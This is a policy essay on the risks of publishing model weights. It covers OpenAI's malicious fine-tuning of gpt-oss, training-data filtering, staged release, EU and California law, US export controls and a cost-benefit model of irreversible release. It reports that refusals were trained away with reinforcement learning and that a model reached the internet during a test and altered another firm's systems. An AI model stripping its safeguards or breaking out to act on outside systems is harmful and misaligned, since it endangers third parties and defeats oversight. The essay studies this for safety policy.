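Developers often test how reliably a model refuses dangerous requests. These tests are a poor measure of an open-weight model's risk, because users can train the refusals away. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers therefore tried to build the most dangerous version they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning.

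The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good infrastructure and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds at a task. First they rewarded answers that complied with unsafe prompts. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model's general ability did not suffer.

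For biology, OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to search the web and gave it public and in-house datasets. Its weakest skill was finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into published protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string.

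The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of four in-house biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web search. It was still worse than human experts at debugging protocols.

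The model did worse at hacking. It scored below o3 on every test and completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures happened because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches, and had little to do with security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but not on a live system while trying to stay unnoticed.

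OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group concluded the model did not reach High in either field. On most biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss, and OpenAI published the weights.

This is a much better test than counting refusals, and other developers could copy it, but it had gaps. The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they underestimated what those models could do and probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. Their training data contained no real undiscovered software flaws, and they ran the model with fairly simple tools. OpenAI was also judging a product it wanted to release. The margin may have been thin in biology, since OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High a month earlier.

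More fundamentally, the result covers only what an attacker could do in August 2025. A provider can retest a hosted model every few months and change it if the results get worse. Published weights stay available to people who later have better methods and data than the testers had, so a model that passes once has to stay safe for as long as anyone keeps the file.

### Filtering the training data

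A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Cutting those datasets seems to have achieved little. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general scores whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. With both models' refusals removed, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict.

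The comparison is loose, because the two models differ in other ways. It also tests only a reduction in the number of relevant documents. A model may still learn a fact well from half as many, so removing nearly all of them could work better. O'Brien and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch with and without text related to biological threats. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, and the filtering caused no measured loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so an attacker with a good search tool could get around part of the protection.

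Filtering dangerous material out of the training data may not work for models a hundred times larger, since they may be able to infer what was left out. It probably also works less well for hacking than for biology, because much of what an attacker needs to know is ordinary programming. But filtering is one of the few safeguards that remain when the weights are copied, and a developer has to choose it before training begins.

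### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer widens access gradually and can stop if something goes wrong. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019. It published four versions of increasing size over nine months, and released the largest only after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Today developers usually start by giving access to selected partners, then offer hosted access, and then perhaps release the weights.

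Each stage of a release has to last long enough to reveal the model's risks. Moonshot AI hosted Kimi K3 for 11 days before publishing its weights, which is enough time to fix bugs but hardly enough to discover how criminals might use the model. Meta opened hosted access to its Muse Spark 1.1 model on 9 July 2026. According to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), Meta disclosed almost four weeks later that the model had reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta could still have changed or suspended that model, but it would not have that option with the next version, 1.2, whose weights it planned to publish.

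Hosted access can't reveal every risk, because most customers use the model with its safeguards on and a patient attacker can wait for the weights. Developers therefore still need to do hostile fine-tuning, as OpenAI did, before releasing the weights.

### Duties in the EU and California

The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess the risks, carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026 (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*). Free open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. A developer does not need the Commission's permission to publish a model.

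Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can still ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model after release, and it can fine a provider that refuses. *Article 3* defines recall only for AI systems, which are the products built on models. Recall there means any measure "aiming to achieve the return to the provider" of a system, or to take it out of service or disable it. The provider of a hosted model can comply in an afternoon by ending access.

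A provider that has published a model's weights could delete its own download page, ask Hugging Face and other hosts to do the same, and write to the business users it knows about. It could not retrieve or disable the remaining copies. Because the definition depends on what a measure aims to do, a provider that made every reasonable effort could probably comply while thousands of copies stayed in use. The power is still useful for removing a model from European companies' products.

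SB 53 defines deployment to include making a model available for copying or modification, so it covers publishing weights. The developer must publish a transparency report before deployment or at the same time. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outsiders took part in them. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A start-up that trains an equally powerful model, but whose revenue is too low to count as a large developer, has to supply little more than its website, a contact, the release date and the intended uses. Because the report can be published with the weights, outsiders may have no time to object. The state can seek a penalty for a missing or false report, but the law does not require approval before release.

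According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, China requires every public-facing AI service to pass a security assessment before launch, and more than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. The assessment also enforces political censorship. Because it applies to services, it may not prevent a company from posting a model's weights online.

### Two American export controls

The January 2025 rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Published weights were exempt because American export law does not cover published technology, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025) adds that the exemption reflected the government's view at the time of the risks and benefits of open models. As a result, a developer would have needed a licence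 to send its weights to one Indian company, and could expect a refusal, but would have needed no licence to publish them for the whole world.

The threshold also rose with the most advanced published model, so a closed model trained with fewer operations than that one needed no licence. Guarding weights achieves little if anyone can download an equally good model, but the number of training operations is a poor measure of ability. If xAI had published Grok 4, the rule would have exempted from licensing every closed model trained with fewer than Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 operations, including some that were much better.

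None of this was tested in practice. The Commerce Department began to rescind the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025).

The directive of 12 June 2026 on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to a statement summarised in MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the directive covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could obey at once because no customer had the weights.

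On 26 June, the government exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June, it terminated the directive (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026), and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

The legal basis was much weaker than the practical one. Mayer Brown points out that in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had not treated remote use of software as an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's authority to remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that authority. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but the directive ended early, so the question may remain unsettled. A government that wants to suspend dangerous models would be better off with a statute written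 for that purpose.

One day after the order, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and advertised it as access without borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the timing was no coincidence. Zhipu must have had the model nearly ready, since training one takes much longer than a day, but the sales pitch was surely a response to the order. British tests put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, so it could not fully replace Mythos 5. But customers who had just lost Fable 5 could download it, and no American order could take it away from them.

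The White House has since set up a voluntary review of new models before release, based on an executive order of 2 June. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported in August that the framework, which the government does not plan to publish, apparently leaves out open-weight models. The review therefore appears to omit the models that the government couldn't suspend after release.

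MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a start-up association. He rejects the argument that users' ability to strip out a model's safeguards makes reviews pointless. Reviewers can test the version without safeguards, as OpenAI did. He would ban models that fail review, and expects hosts and download platforms to make the ban effective. Companies' past withdrawals of models suggest that a ban would stop casual users but would be less effective against determined ones than he hopes.

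### What an irreversible decision costs

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a decision can't be reversed and better information is coming, waiting has a value that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. The same reasoning applies to releasing model weights.

Suppose that a model yields a benefit b in each of two periods, and that there is a 10% chance it will cause harm H in the second. The developer learns before the second period whether the harm would happen. If it publishes now, the expected value is:

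2b − 0.1H

If the developer waits, it loses the first period's benefit and publishes only if the model turns out to be safe, so waiting is worth 0.9b. Waiting is better than publishing now when 0.9b > 2b − 0.1H, or H > 11b. But publishing now is still better than never publishing for any harm below 20b. A developer that asks only whether the benefits exceed the expected harm will therefore publish too early when H is between 11b and 20b. At H = 15b, for example, publishing now is worth 0.5b and waiting is worth 0.9b.

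If the developer could recall the model, it would collect b in the first period and withdraw the model if the news was bad. Releasing first would then be worth b + 0.9b = 1.9b, which is b more than waiting, however large the harm is. Hosted access comes close to this case, which is a good reason to let companies launch hosted models on weaker evidence of safety than they would need before publishing weights.

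Hosting first also reduces the benefit lost by waiting. If hosting provides 80% of the benefit in the first period, hosting and then publishing a safe model yields 0.8b + 0.9b = 1.7b. Hosting first is then better than immediate publication if H exceeds 3b.

The result depends heavily on learning something during the delay. Suppose tests catch only half of the dangerous models. Waiting without hosting is then worth 0.95b − 0.05H, which beats immediate release only when H is above 21b, and when H is that high, never publishing is better still. With these numbers, tests must catch at least 53% of dangerous models before waiting is the best choice for any value of H, so a compulsory delay without good tests would lose the benefits and prevent very little harm.

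The probability of harm matters just as much. If it is 1% instead of 10%, waiting is better only when the harm exceeds 101b. People who disagree about releasing a model may accept all of this arithmetic but have estimates of the probability that differ by a factor of ten.

### Ten developers

The example has a single developer, but several companies may have similar models, and any one of them can publish without the others' consent. Suppose ten developers each have a model that would be better kept private, and each has a 5% chance of misjudging it and releasing the weights. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does so is:

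1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

With 20 developers, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 64%. To keep the chance below 5% with ten developers, each would have to make it no more than about 0.5% of the time. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. The most optimistic member of the group decides for everybody and is also the most likely to have underestimated the danger.

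Real developers influence one another. If they share their test results, they are less likely to make separate mistakes. If they compete, the first release gives the others an excuse to follow. A law that bound all ten would replace their separate judgements with one, but the developers are not all in one country. If a law reliably stopped seven of them, there would still be a 14% chance that at least one of the other three would release its weights.

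Giving more governments a veto also makes a mistake more likely. If ten governments could each block a harmless model worldwide, and each had a 5% chance of doing so, there would be a 40% chance that at least one blocked it. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a better argument for a common release standard than for giving every government a veto.

### The case for open release

Open publication limits the power of the companies that train leading models and the governments that supervise them. Under the June directive, for example, a single letter cut off customers all over the world who had done nothing wrong. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, then advised its customers to use open-weight models so they could "control their fate".

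A government that can block releases for safety reasons could use safety as a pretext to block a model it dislikes. A law could reduce this danger, but not remove it, by covering only models that fail a published test, giving developers a right of appeal, and lapsing once equally capable weights are freely available. This danger should be enough to rule out restricting the great majority of models, which could not help anyone kill thousands of people.

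Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, against the July 2026 break-in. A defender with its own copy can analyse attack code without worrying that the model will refuse, keep private records on its own machines, and carry on if a provider closes its account. Stout wants policymakers to preserve a mix of open and proprietary models partly so that defensive tools can spread widely. GLM-5.2 had been out for only a few weeks at the time, so if a rule had delayed its release by two months, Hugging Face would have had to find something else.

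Developers can give defenders early access to closed models, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but they tend to choose large organisations. The June order also shut those partners out of Mythos 5 for two weeks. Any delay in release therefore harms defenders. A delay is easier to justify for a model that could help design a pathogen than for one that finds software flaws, because defenders can also use the latter to fix their own code.

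Restrictions in one country may move users to models from another. William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict controls encourage buyers to switch suppliers and other countries to develop alternatives. He says this happened with night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption, among other goods. A commentary in Just Security predicts that ending American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would steer the world towards Chinese models. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of the use of the top models in 2026.

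American limits on publishing weights can't have caused that rise, because there were none. Price and quality are more likely explanations. But the figures show that customers will readily use a Chinese model, so if a rule bound only American developers, they would lose business, and the rule would delay the spread of a dangerous ability at most until Chinese developers caught up. MacCarthy would instead make safety testing a condition of selling any model in the United States, foreign or domestic, and use access to that market as leverage in talks with China. That would give Chinese companies with American customers a reason to submit to tests, but it would not stop a developer that was content to give its weights away.

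There is also little evidence of added risk. In 2024 the NTIA advised the government to collect evidence and compare it with set thresholds before changing its approach to open-weight models. OpenAI looked for added risk in gpt-oss and found little. Wallace and colleagues still expect that even small open models may reach the High level if progress continues. They recommend judging a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds, because small increases add up.

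When the evidence is weak, requiring a test makes more sense than banning a release, because a test costs far less than wrongly banning a safe model or releasing a dangerous one. The expense would still be harder on small developers. OpenAI can easily afford a million dollars of hostile fine-tuning, but the same test would have added 5% to the $20 million that Arcee spent on its model. Government laboratories could run the tests for smaller developers, much as British and American testers examined Kimi K3's hacking skills in July 2026.
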